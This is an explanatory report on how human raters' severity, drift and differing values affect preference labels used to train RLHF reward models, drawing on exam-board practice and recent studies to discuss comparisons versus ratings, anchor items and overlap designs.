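# Keeping human preference labels for reward models calibrated across raters and over time

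## Preference labels, reward models and raters' standards

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's responses. It takes a request and a response and returns one number, which is higher for a better response. To build a reward model, AI developers pay people to read responses and record which one they prefer, or how good they find each one. The developers then fit the reward model to many thousands of these records, called preference labels, and use its scores to train chatbots and similar systems. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

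The people who supply preference labels don't all apply the same standards. Some are stricter than others, and the same person may judge differently after a few months. Exam boards have long had this problem with their markers, and much of the evidence on how to fix it comes from them. In this report, a rater is anyone who scores or compares pieces of work, and a labeller is a rater paid to produce training data.

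### From one judgement to a trained model

In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives an example of a preference label. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. Response B says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff" and that it is basically just physics. A labeller reads both and picks A. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one as a single label.

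The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer on top, which turns the model's internal representation of a finished response into a single number. To get from choices to numbers, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In words: each item has a strength, and the probability that a judge prefers the first item to the second is the first item's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of item *i* is written as $e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score, this becomes

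$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training makes the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising the negative logarithm of the formula over all the stored pairs. Suppose an untrained reward model scores the vague answer about the sky (B) half a point above the good one (A). It then gives the labeller's choice, A, a probability of 38%, and the training step raises A's score relative to B's.

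The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a reward model trained this way has no fixed zero and no built-in threshold for "good enough".

In the last step, the developer lets the chatbot answer fresh prompts, has the reward model score each answer, and changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from its starting point. No labeller reads these new answers. The standard that labellers applied to the pairs they saw now affects a far larger number of responses, so a flaw in that standard matters more than it would in a one-off survey.

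### Comparisons and ratings

Picking A over B is a comparison. The labeller could instead have rated each response separately on a scale from 1 to 5, giving, say, a 5 to the scattering answer and a 2 to the vague one. Many labelling interfaces combine the two methods by asking for a graded comparison ("A is much better", "A is slightly better"), with or without the option of a tie.

According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. They often reduce even graded comparisons to a winner and a loser before training. Meta did use the strength of the preference for its language model Llama 2, by requiring a larger gap in score for pairs with a clear winner. It dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at scale.

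A developer can also train a reward model directly on ratings, by fitting it to predict the number the labeller gave. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared this approach with training on pairwise comparisons, using the same prompts and responses. Their labellers first rated each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including helpfulness, and then compared the pair on a six-step scale with no tie. On RewardBench, a test in which a reward model must give the better of two responses the higher score, the best model trained on ratings reached 93.0%, and the best one trained from scratch on comparisons reached 92.7%. Training the ratings model further on comparisons gave 93.7%. These 2024 results come from one base model, and a gap of 0.3 points is too small to show which approach is better, but the results give developers a reason to collect both kinds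 of label.

In the same data, the gap between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated closely with the stated preference (0.90). Yet when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is coarse, and a comparison recovers some of the differences it misses. A rating shows how good a response is, not only whether it was better than the other one. But it also reflects how strict the labeller is, which a comparison does not, since someone who rates everything a point low will still pick the same winner.

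Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge most pairs and measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 on the raw comparisons. They then kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and discarded pairs where even those three were far apart or averaged zero. Kappa rose to 0.878. Some of that rise is automatic, because discarding disagreements increases agreement among the judgements that remain, so it is weak evidence that the labellers share a standard.

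### Where human labels stand in 2026

Human labels are no longer the only way to score a model's answers. For some tasks a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a sum with the correct result or running software against its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make tasks checkable wherever they can, because a program is cheap to run and returns the same score every time. It concedes that open-ended helpfulness is mostly hard to check this way.

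For open-ended work, the main alternative to human labellers is an AI judge. Developers can ask a capable language model to choose between two responses and train on its choices. Or they can write a rubric, have the judge assess each criterion and combine the results into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that this second method makes training depend heavily on the quality of the judge. A statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that an AI judge's bias or overconfidence can distort the goal of training, and that many systems therefore keep some human supervision to anchor quality.

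*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a small set of human labels as the standard for a larger set of AI labels. It defines the AI judge's bias as any departure from the probabilities with which humans choose, so human choices are correct by definition. If the raters' standard shifted during data collection, the method would presumably count the shift as AI bias.

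Some developers still prefer human labels to AI ones. For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), researchers trained a reward model on human choices between plans for repairing damage caused by an AI agent. They could have given an AI judge the same rubric, but people may weigh its criteria differently from one situation to the next, and their choices reflect those differences.

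Nobody outside the companies can say what share of preference labels comes from humans. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes human feedback as still central to this stage of training, although developers now use much more than human feedback alone. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says most model providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process. Both claims are passing remarks that aren't based on a count. Lambert says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

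### How raters' standards differ

The table gives invented scores from three raters who judged the same five responses on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Response 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Rater Y | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Rater Z | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.4 |

Rater Y gives every response exactly one point less than Rater X, so both rank the five responses in the same order. This is severity, a consistent tendency to score work lower than others would. The opposite is leniency. Eckes (2017) reports in *Rater effects*, an overview of research on human scoring in examinations, that specialists generally regard severity and leniency as the most widespread and most harmful rater errors.

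Rater Z has the same mean as Rater X, so a manager who looked only at averages would miss the difference between them. Z uses only two points of the scale, while X uses four, and Z gives the weakest response the same score as the next two. Avoiding the ends of the scale, so that good and bad work receive similar scores, is called central tendency.

Y is too severe compared with the average of the three raters (3.07). But suppose a panel of experts had studied the five responses beforehand and agreed on scores of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. By that standard, Y is accurate and the other two are lenient. Eckes distinguishes between comparing raters with each other and comparing them with an outside standard, and warns that raters can agree closely and still be inaccurate.

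Drift is a change in a rater's standard over time, with the work held equal. If Y scores the same five responses again in six months and the mean rises to 3.0, Y has drifted towards leniency. If instead all three raters become stricter and each one's mean falls by 0.4, the pool's average also falls by 0.4, and Y is still 0.67 below it. This is pool-wide drift. Comparing current raters with one another cannot reveal it, because no one has moved relative to the others. Detecting it requires an anchor item, which has a fixed reference score or an earlier set of labels and is slipped into the ordinary work.

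There is reason to expect preference labels in particular to drift. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert lists among the weak points of RLHF that people's preferences shift during and after labelling, and that they depend on context and on how the question is framed.

Raters are calibrated when they apply the same standard as one another and the same standard as before. (In machine learning the word more often describes a match between stated probabilities and actual outcomes, which is a different matter.)

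### What exam boards do about it

Exam boards faced this problem first because an essay has no answer key and a candidate's future can depend on who marks it. Francis Edgeworth, a statistician and economist, wrote about "the element of chance" in competitive examinations in 1890. The scale of the work has grown since. Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, reported around 73,000 examiner contracts in its delivery report for 2025, covering more than 17 million scripts from GCSE, AS and A level students, too many for any single examiner to impose one standard on.

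Exam boards in England prepare examiners in up to three phases before marking begins, according to the report *Online standardisation*. Examiners first read students' papers alongside a provisional mark scheme. They then practise on work for which they can look up the definitive mark and the reasons for it. Finally, they take a test, marking a set of answers to determine whether they may begin. ETS, a large American testing organisation, runs similar tests and repeats them at intervals. Its *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) notes that scoring staff often call them calibration tests, because they are meant to bring raters back into line with the rubric and with each other.

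During marking, the main tool is the hidden check item. Senior examiners agree the mark for a selection of real answers, and the board mixes these "seeds" into each examiner's queue. An examiner who strays far from the agreed mark may have to stop, retrain and pass a check before continuing, and the board may correct earlier marking (Ofqual, *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, 2026). Seeds typically make up about 5% of the work (Ofqual, *Marking consistency metrics*, 2016). ETS used about the same rate in one programme with a stable and experienced pool, and doubled it in another where people scored only once a year. Supervisors also re-score some of each rater's work.

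ETS also monitors the rater pool as a whole. In the programme with the experienced raters, staff took 2,000 responses from the previous three years, mixed them unannounced into the current work and compared the new scores with the old. They flagged a task for drift if the responses that had originally received a given score now averaged more than 0.25 points above or below it. This procedure can catch pool-wide drift, but it requires an archive, tasks that recur from year to year, and money to pay raters to rescore old responses.

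### The question

A company that buys preference labels can copy some of this, but agreed marks are hard to obtain when the task is to say which of two poems is better. The company can instead give comparative feedback, a report that shows each rater's scores beside the pooled distribution, which is the spread of all raters' scores over some period. This costs little and needs no panel of experts. It does require some overlap, meaning items that more than one rater has labelled, because otherwise the company cannot tell a strict rater from one who was given poor work. The company also needs to be cautious about raters with few labels, whose averages can vary widely by chance. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate for one rater toward the average of all raters, more strongly the fewer labels the rater has given.

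Even if showing raters where they stand relative to the pool keeps standards together in some workforces, it may not do so in one that is paid, anonymous and always changing. Most examiners in England are current or former teachers, with an average of ten years' experience of examining, so they have years in which to learn from reports on the previous season's marking. Preference labels for the most popular language models come from professional workforces, often through an outside vendor. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as six weekly deliveries, which gives a labeller about a month and a half to learn from feedback. The first weeks are used for calibration, and much of the early data is thrown away.

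## Deciding which differences between raters need correcting

A company that has bought six weeks of labelling should not use that time to correct differences between raters that don't harm its reward model. Even large differences can be harmless, while some that barely show in any rater's average score still change what the model learns. Whether a difference matters depends mostly on what the company asks its raters to do and how it combines their answers.

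### What a comparison removes

A rating is made up of the quality of the response, the severity of the rater, and noise:

$$y_{ri} = \theta_i - \rho_r + \varepsilon_{ri}$$

Here $y_{ri}$ is the score rater *r* gives to response *i*, $\theta_i$ is the response's true quality, $\rho_r$ is the rater's severity (negative for a lenient rater), and $\varepsilon_{ri}$ is noise from everything that changes from one judgement to the next, such as tiredness or a misread sentence. True quality here means only the score a rater of average severity would give if the noise averaged out.

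Now suppose one rater reads responses A and B and picks whichever seems better. The choice depends on the difference between the two impressions:

$$y_{rA}-y_{rB} = (\theta_A-\rho_r+\varepsilon_{rA})-(\theta_B-\rho_r+\varepsilon_{rB}) = (\theta_A-\theta_B)+(\varepsilon_{rA}-\varepsilon_{rB})$$

The severity appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. Rater Y, who scored every response a point below Rater X in the earlier table, would still pick the same winners. Uniform leniency or severity cannot bias a preference label when one rater compares both responses, so a company that collects only such labels gains nothing by asking Y to be more generous.

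Exam researchers have used the same argument in favour of comparing essays instead of marking them. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, point out that only the distance between two essays on a judge's scale matters, not their positions on it, provided that the judges can perceive differences in quality and share criteria for it. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, covers the theory behind the method and its use in checking whether different exam boards hold candidates to the same standard.

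The cancellation also requires the rater to compare the two responses directly. If a developer instead infers the preference from two separate ratings by the same person, the limits of the scale can hide it. A lenient rater who would give a 5 and a 6 has to give two 5s on a five-point scale, so the ratings no longer show which response the rater preferred.

For ratings in whole numbers, specialists in measurement often replace the simple sum with a model of the odds of moving up one step. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one such model, the many-facet Rasch model, to people and AI judges who scored summaries from 1 to 5 on several dimensions:

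$$\frac{\Pr(\text{score } k+1)}{\Pr(\text{score } k)} = e^{\,\theta_i-\rho_r-h_d-t_k}$$

The left side is the odds that rater *r* gives a score of *k* + 1 rather than *k*. Quality and severity mean the same as before. $h_d$ is larger for a dimension *d* on which high scores are hard to get, and $t_k$ is larger for a step that raters are reluctant to take. Severity is still subtracted, but now inside the exponent. Whether we can estimate severity from real data depends on which raters labelled which items.

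### What a comparison leaves in

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects as an assumption of the Bradley–Terry model. The model can tolerate one such effect, severity, but several others still affect the label when raters compare responses.

Raters differ in how sharply they discriminate between good and bad responses. The formula can allow for this with a multiplier $a_r$ for each rater:

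$$P_r(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_r(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

If two responses are truly one logit apart (the unit of Bradley–Terry scores), a rater with a discrimination of 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, a rater at 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and a rater at 0 picks it half the time. Any rater above 0 still favours the better response, so careless raters do not reverse the order once there are enough labels, but they do make the gap look smaller. If half the labels come from raters at 1 and half from raters at 0.5, the better response wins about 68% of the time, and a reward model fitted to those choices will estimate the gap at 0.74 logits.

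Shrinking the gaps between reward scores by the same factor across the whole dataset does little harm. The harm is greater if reliable raters label the coding prompts and less reliable ones label the medical prompts, because the gap between good and bad medical answers is then too small. The penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point stays the same, so training optimizes medical quality less strongly than code quality. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) discusses versions of the pairwise comparison model that estimate each rater's reliability along with the quality of the items.

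Some raters also favour the response they read first, or the one they read last. A bias of 0.2 logits turns an even split between equally good responses into 55–45. In the data from Wang and colleagues, labellers preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. This may be an order effect, or the second slot may have held more answers from stronger models, and the researchers could not tell which. Studies that control the order suggest that the average human bias is small. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that, in data with randomised order, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60% of the time. In the multilingual study *PARIKSHA* (2024), researchers repeated 10% of comparisons with the options swapped, and people were over 90% consistent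 on average.

Even if the pool as a whole chooses each position equally often, some raters could still favour one position and some the other. Randomising the answer order for every rater takes little effort and deals with most of this, since it turns the bias into noise. The bias is dangerous when the newer model's answer always appears in the same position.

Raters also draw the line between "slightly better" and "much better" in different places, and they differ in how close two responses must be before they call a tie. In *WorldJen* (2026), a test of video generators, seven people made 2,696 comparisons and attached one of three confidence labels to each choice. They varied substantially in how they used those labels, independently of which video they picked. Lambert notes that the number of points on such a scale and whether raters can call a tie also change the data.

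Differences in how strongly raters state their preferences do no damage if the developer keeps only the winner of each pair. But for their best reward model trained from scratch on comparisons, Wang and colleagues weighted each pair by the stated strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Ignoring strength lowered the RewardBench score by 1.2 points. Weighting by strength means that a labeller who writes "much better" where a colleague would write "slightly better" can count for three times as much. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging three people's judgements of each pair before training.

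The most serious differences are in what raters care about. Suppose response A scores 5 for accuracy and 3 for caution, and response B scores 4 and 5. A rater who gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and caution 0.3 prefers A, by 4.4 to 4.3. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B wins by 4.4 to 4.2. The label flips even though nobody has become stricter. It will flip the same way on every pair with the same trade-off, so a reward model will learn that preference as readily as any other.

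Traits other than accuracy affect which responses people prefer. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, human participants were more likely to rank a response best if it was more specific or more sycophantic. Each unit of measured specificity multiplied the odds by 1.33, and each unit of measured sycophancy multiplied them by 1.18. These odds ratios are averages over people, so they do not measure how much raters differ.

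In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in two rounds, with a median gap of 23 days. The relative importance they placed on criteria such as originality, clarity and feasibility stayed stable, which offers some reassurance about change over time. But three weeks is a short time, and scientists judging ideas in their own field probably have firmer priorities than someone judging the tone of a chatbot.

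### Where leniency comes back

Rater severity matters again whenever a label depends on a fixed point on the scale. A reward model trained to predict ratings learns from $\theta_i - \rho_r$ rather than $\theta_i$. If lenient raters label most of the poems and strict ones most of the code, the reward model will overvalue poems. Assigning raters to items at random turns this bias into noise, which is better but still reduces accuracy.

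A rater's leniency also affects safe/unsafe verdicts, but only in borderline cases, which are the ones a safety team cares about most. If harm scores above 50 out of 100 count as unsafe, a rater who is five points too lenient will score a request at 47 when its true score is 52, and pass it. The same rater could still say correctly which of two requests is worse.

Some comparison tasks also include an absolute judgment. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model that last option as a threshold, in which a voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below some acceptable quality *r*. They analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged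 17.1% over the period, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, it rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend.

This is direct evidence of the cancellation, because the same people gave both absolute and relative verdicts on the same answers. The rise also appeared within individual voters (1.90 points a month), although the researchers identified voters by network address, which several people may share. The rise remained after controlling for language, topic and difficulty, but the researchers could not see the text of the prompts, so these controls may have missed some change in what people asked.

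Differences in labellers' severity can still affect comparisons if labellers are allowed to reject both responses. Wang and colleagues let labellers mark a pair "neither response is valid" and excluded those judgements from the data. A strict labeller will use this option more often and so contribute fewer comparisons between weak responses. The remaining labels are sound, but the reward model is trained on fewer examples of the difference between bad and slightly less bad responses.

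The worst damage comes from pairs built out of different raters' scores. A developer with a pile of single ratings may be tempted to take two responses to the same prompt and call the one with the higher score the winner. Suppose response A is truly worth 4.0 and response B 4.5. A lenient rater scores A at 4.6, and a severe one scores B at 4.1. On paper A wins by half a point, when in truth it loses by half a point. If *r* scored A and *s* scored B, then, leaving out noise,

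$$y_{rA}-y_{sB}=(\theta_A-\theta_B)-(\rho_r-\rho_s)$$

With the numbers from the example, this is −0.5 − (−0.6 − 0.4) = +0.5. The order reverses whenever the difference in severity shifts the scores in the opposite direction from the true gap, and by more than that gap. This can happen even when both raters are consistent, and the developer could not detect it from the stored pair.

How often this happens depends on the spread of severity in the pool. Suppose severities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point, and the developer assigns raters at random. A response that is truly half a point better would then lose about 24% of the time because of differences in severity alone. The label is then wrong, and the loss is the same as if one person had read both responses and chosen A.

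Wang and colleagues report that comparisons derived from ratings worked less well for training than comparisons labellers made directly. They suspect that people judge differently when they rate responses one at a time. When different people score the two responses, differences in how severely they rate would be another reason.

The developer has to correct the scores before building pairs from them, while each score is still linked to its rater. Adjusting the finished reward model for each rater is too late. Raj (2026) proves in *PEBS* that adding a constant to a reward model's scores and multiplying them by a positive number leaves their order unchanged.

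### Drift that looks like a better model

Companies usually collect labels on a new model later than on the old one. If the raters' standard changes in between, the difference in ratings reflects both that change and any difference between the models. For example, if the pool became 0.3 points more lenient over six months, a new model that was no better than the old one would score 0.3 points higher.

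| | True quality | Mean rating in January | Mean rating in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| New model | 3.5 | not yet built | 3.8 |

A manager who compares the old model's January score with the new model's July score sees a gain of 0.3. To find the mistake, the manager would need the old model's July score, which the company has only if it pays raters to judge old responses again.

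Training on both batches makes the problem worse. Suppose the new model uses more headings. The reward model receives only the text, not the date, so it can attribute the extra 0.3 to any feature that is more common in the July responses, including headings. The chatbot then learns to use more headings, whether or not raters prefer them.

Zhang and colleagues designed their study to detect shifts in how raters score over time. In the first round, each researcher rated six ideas from an AI system and one human-written idea. The team then tuned the system's selection of ideas to those ratings and ran a second round, which included the same human-written idea without telling the researchers. That idea scored 0.44 points higher the second time on a ten-point scale. After the team corrected for this shift, the apparent gain from tuning disappeared.

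The 0.44 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the study does not establish that the raters became more lenient. On average, nearly three of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds, which left limited room for improvement. The study does show how a developer could report progress from such ratings even when a single control item is enough to put the claim in doubt.

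Drift in raters' standards can also hide progress. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on Chatbot Arena in August 2024 would beat a typical one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Voters seem to have raised their standards about as fast as the models improved, so tracking only these votes would have missed the improvement.

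Anchor items help in both directions, and unchanged models can serve the same purpose. Chen and colleagues used other models' pairs to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted that from each model's results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction worked because the drift was shared, so it would not help a company whose raters had each drifted in a different direction.

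Comparing the old and new models directly avoids the problem if only the raters' severity has changed. But if raters have come to care more about length, for example, a wordier new model would win more often without being better by the original standard. The flat trend on Arena is evidence against a general breakdown in voters' ability to tell the models apart, but it cannot rule out a change in how much voters value different qualities that happened not to favour either side.

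### Unstable answers and real disagreement

Every difference discussed so far has been a departure from a standard the raters were supposed to share. Raters can also disagree because there is no such standard, or because one of them has no settled opinion. Correcting a rater for severity makes no sense in either case.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, focus on raters who have no opinion. They draw on survey research, which has found that people often answer questions they have no view on. They divide labels into genuine preferences, preferences that people form on the spot, products of a faulty task, and "non-attitudes", which carry no information about what the person values, and look for each kind in two public datasets.

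In PRISM, people from 75 countries conversed with language models and scored the replies. The researchers picked out 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a scale of about 100. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes. In one, a person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the person seemed to have switched between reasonable ways of looking at the reply. One person gave both 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can come across as balanced or as evasive. The researchers classified the cases by their own reading. Because they selected for inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common such labels are overall.

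The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. Many of the requests were chosen because they were borderline. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency indirectly. They sorted the requests into themes such as child harm or privacy, and compared how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme with how widely they varied within random selections of that person's ratings. They then split the raters at the median into a more consistent and a less consistent half, drew five raters at a time, and recorded whether most of the five rated each request above 50.

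Their headline result is that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. The paper's appendix does not support that figure. It lists 17 of 150 requests (11.3%) that changed when the researchers used only the consistent half, and 11 (7.3%) that changed when they used only the inconsistent half. Only their sum, 28 of 150 or 18.7%, comes near the headline figure, and that sum does not measure the effect of removing inconsistent raters. Unless the analysis left out many requests without mentioning it, 11% is the better figure.

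Even the 11% is hard to interpret, because the filter removed lenient raters along with inconsistent ones and the design cannot separate the two effects. The consistent half rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. Dropping the other half therefore raises the average by about 6.6 points, not by the 13 that the paper gives for the effect of filtering. With a fixed cut-off at 50, a shift of that size will change the labels of some borderline requests even if no rater in either half was inconsistent.

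Another weakness of the measure is that requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who carefully separates mild requests about privacy from alarming ones will show more variation within the theme than one who finds them all bad. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether filtering on this measure produces a better reward model. A company that wants to remove unstable labels would do better to show raters the same item twice, as the paper recommends, and to check that the raters it drops are not simply the lenient ones.

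Li and colleagues use the same data to argue against averaging away differences between raters, which they treat as information about how people understand harm. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Models that accounted for the individual rater also predicted ratings better than models that assumed a consensus. If a company trains all raters towards the average, it loses whatever the minority knew or valued, and the developer will not find out that raters disagreed.

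That is a good argument, but these findings support it less strongly than they seem to. If liberal raters score every request a few points lower, a difference in leniency would produce the same data. Background traits on their own accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or about 7% when the researchers let the traits combine. Differences that depend on the content are better evidence of differing values. For instance, political affiliation changed how much weight raters gave to harm to children, which strictness alone would not explain. Li and colleagues found real but small effects of this kind.

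Raters can also share a scale and still hold different values. Li and colleagues gave everyone the same two reference points, a question about the weather for 0 and a request for help with child trafficking for 100, and told them to place everything in between according to their own values. Two people can agree on what a 70 means and disagree about whether a particular request deserves one. Their disagreement is easier to see once they agree on the scale, because a 20-point gap can no longer come from one of them just using higher numbers.

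To decide which differences between raters to correct, a company can compare them across kinds of items and ask raters to label some items again. If a gap is about the same size on every kind of item, one rater is stricter than another, and the gap is worth correcting wherever absolute ratings matter. If a rater answers the same item differently a week later, there is no stable difference to correct, and the company needs a clearer question, more labels, or no label for that item. If a gap recurs on particular topics and the rater gives the same answers when asked again, the rater either reads the instructions differently or has a different view of what is good.

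A company cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a labeller has departed from its instructions or has interpreted something they leave open. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three labellers, one of whom takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and the third actionable. If each is consistent, repeated items will not flag any of them. The company has to ask the labellers for their reasons and then decide whether its instructions settle the question. If the instructions say that accuracy comes before warmth, a labeller who favours warmth over accuracy is miscalibrated. If they leave the question open, pushing that labeller towards the rest of the pool would hide a real disagreement.

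Pairwise comparisons protect against differences in rater severity, but they can hide disagreement between raters. Suppose 60% of raters firmly prefer response A and 40% firmly prefer B. A Bradley–Terry model fits this with a gap of about 0.4 logits in favour of A, just as it would if every rater only mildly preferred A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot reveal the mix of preferences when raters differ, and that identifying it takes rankings of three or more responses. On contested questions, a company that wants to know whether its raters are divided or only have mild preferences therefore needs to collect some of those rankings, and to keep each rater's answers separate instead of storing only the winner.

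## Assigning items so that severity can be measured

A company that wants to correct for severity has to plan for it before labelling starts, because a rater's average score depends on the quality of the responses as well as the rater's severity. Suppose rater P scores 0.4 points too low and rater Q 0.4 points too high. P receives good responses, worth 4.0 on average, and Q receives weaker ones, worth 3.0. P's average is then 3.6 and Q's is 3.4, so Q looks stricter. If P and Q never labelled the same response, and nobody knows how the company assigned the responses, no later analysis can correct this.

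If every rater scores every item, differences in severity don't bias comparisons between items. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative decisions in teams, four raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. All four scored all 148 submissions, so every team faced the same mix of strict and lenient raters, and correcting for severity left the teams' scores unchanged. A company with 200 labellers and tens of thousands of responses can't afford to have everyone score everything, but it can get much of the benefit by assigning items at random, giving a share of each batch to more than one rater, and inserting anchor items. It can then estimate each rater's severity and decide whom to flag.

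### Random assignment

If a computer assigns the responses at random, P and Q can expect responses of the same average quality, so a large gap between their average scores must come mainly from the raters themselves. *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation* (Song, LeBeau and Lee, 2021) reports that averaging scores removes severity only under random assignment, and that testing programmes rarely randomise completely. Labelling companies may not either, because raters pick their own tasks or because only nurses are qualified to judge the medical prompts. A company can still randomise among the raters qualified for each kind of prompt, and it should do so within each batch so that a new model's responses don't all go to whoever joined last.

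Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, describe a company that nearly missed an improvement because its raters changed. They studied 2,611 recordings of job interviews that an AI agent conducted between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored recordings throughout, and a second scored roughly half of each batch from late May. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. But in the nine batches that both reviewers worked on, the second gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for that gap, scores rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month. The first reviewer's scores alone rose by a similar amount, 0.124.

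Each recording went to a single reviewer, so this comparison assumes that neither reviewer regularly got the harder interviews. With around a hundred recordings per reviewer in a typical batch, chance alone would not produce a gap that large. A labeller with 25 ratings could easily have been given harder items by chance.

### Overlap

Overlap reduces the dependence on luck, because when two raters label the same response, a difference between their labels can't come from their having been given different work. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils, sends a random 5% of answers to a second scorer in its large state samples and 25% in its smaller national ones. That is enough to check how consistent the scoring is overall, but a company that wants a separate estimate for each rater also has to give every rater enough of the shared items.

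Which raters share items with each other matters just as much. *Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997) compares plans for 12 judges rating three essays from each of 32 candidates. If every judge reads every essay, the plan needs 1,152 ratings. A plan that rotates the essays among the judges needs 180. The smallest plan needs only 96, one per essay, and still puts all the judges on a common scale, although with low precision. It works because each candidate's three essays go to three different judges, and the analysis treats the candidate's ability as the same in all three. Unrelated chatbot responses have no shared author in this sense, so a labelling company can't copy the smallest plan and has to pay for some responses to be labelled by two raters.

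The shared items also have to connect the whole pool of raters. Linacre gives the example of one panel that rates only boys and another that rates only girls. If the girls get higher scores, they may have performed better or had the more lenient panel, and the data fit both explanations equally well. The same problem would arise if a company's English-speaking and German-speaking labellers shared items only within their own language group. Linacre suggests moving some judges between the panels, or having each panel rate some of the other's candidates. If the organisers assigned candidates to the panels at random, they can instead assume that both groups are equally able on average. This takes no extra work, but the result depends on how well the randomisation balanced the groups.

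Even when shared items connect every rater in a pool, some comparisons of severity can be imprecise. Suppose raters share items in a chain, 25 between the first and second rater, another 25 between the second and third, and so on. If each label carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, the measured difference in severity between two neighbours has a standard error of 0.25. Errors accumulate along the chain, so for raters ten links apart the standard error is 0.8, which is too large to be useful on a five-point scale. Pairing raters at random keeps the chains short, and having everyone label a common set of items removes the need for them.

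Zhang and Esposito recommend sending a fraction of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater on every batch, so that the company can compare both raters and batches.

### Anchor items

Overlap can't reveal pool-wide drift. Suppose everyone in the pool becomes 0.3 points more lenient. If $\bar y_r$ was rater *r*'s average before the change and $\bar y$ was the pool's, the rater's deviation from the pool is now

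$$(\bar y_r+0.3)-(\bar y+0.3)=\bar y_r-\bar y$$

which is exactly what it was before. A more elaborate statistical model would not help either. Scores depend on the difference between a response's quality and the rater's severity, so a pool that has become 0.3 points more lenient produces the same data as a set of responses that are all 0.3 points better. Analysts usually deal with this by setting the average severity to zero. The model then reports the pool's new generosity as better responses.

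Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this limit and have to assume that their two reviewers didn't grow more lenient together. Having the reviewers rescore some of the March recordings in August would test this assumption.

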